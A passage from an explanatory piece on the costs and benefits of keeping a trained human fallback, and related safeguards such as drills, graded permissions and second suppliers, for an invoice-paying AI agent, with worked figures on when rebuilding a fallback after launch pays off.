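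The invoice firm could copy the pilots' rule by letting the agent pay without approval only if staff have completed a drill in the past 90 days. A manager who cut the fallback to save 5 a month would then lose the 40 a month that the agent's autonomy saves. This protects the fallback better than a line in the budget does, but an outsider would have to enforce the rule, as with an expiry date, to stop the firm from repealing it.

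### Adding preparations after launch

A firm that launched without preparing can still add some of these safeguards later, but they differ a lot in cost.

| Preparation | Obstacle it reduces | Adding it after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Work kept with people | Lost skill, and no way to measure the agent's effect | Expensive once experienced staff have left |
| Drills | Lapsed logins and outdated procedures | Possible, but the first drill may go badly |
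| Graded settings | Having to choose between full autonomy and none | Usually cheap, such as 60 for a limit to known suppliers |
| Narrow, dated permissions | Other companies' reliance on the agent | Easy for new products, but existing users may object |
| Second supplier | Vendor lock-in only | Slow if prompts need rebuilding or the model needs security approval |
| Contract terms | Promises to suppliers and customers | Usually has to wait until the next renewal |

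Suppose that a year after launch, the clerk has gone and the firm decides it wants a fallback. It would have to recruit and train someone while still paying for the agent, at a cost of perhaps 400, and then spend 5 a month to keep that person in practice, for a total of 520 over two years. The fallback would save only 450 if the firm later withdrew the agent's autonomy, so the savings alone would not justify it. If the firm also counts the five and a half months of delay the fallback would avoid, at a harm of 100, it is worth building only when the chance of withdrawal is above two-thirds.

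The firm would have a better option if the clerk had only moved to another department. Retraining her might cost 100, or 220 with two years of practice. This would be worthwhile if the chance of withdrawal were above about 28%, again counting the delay.

A firm that can't decide whether it needs a fallback should therefore keep one at launch and review it later. Six months of practice for the clerk would cost the firm 30, and the firm could drop the fallback at any time.
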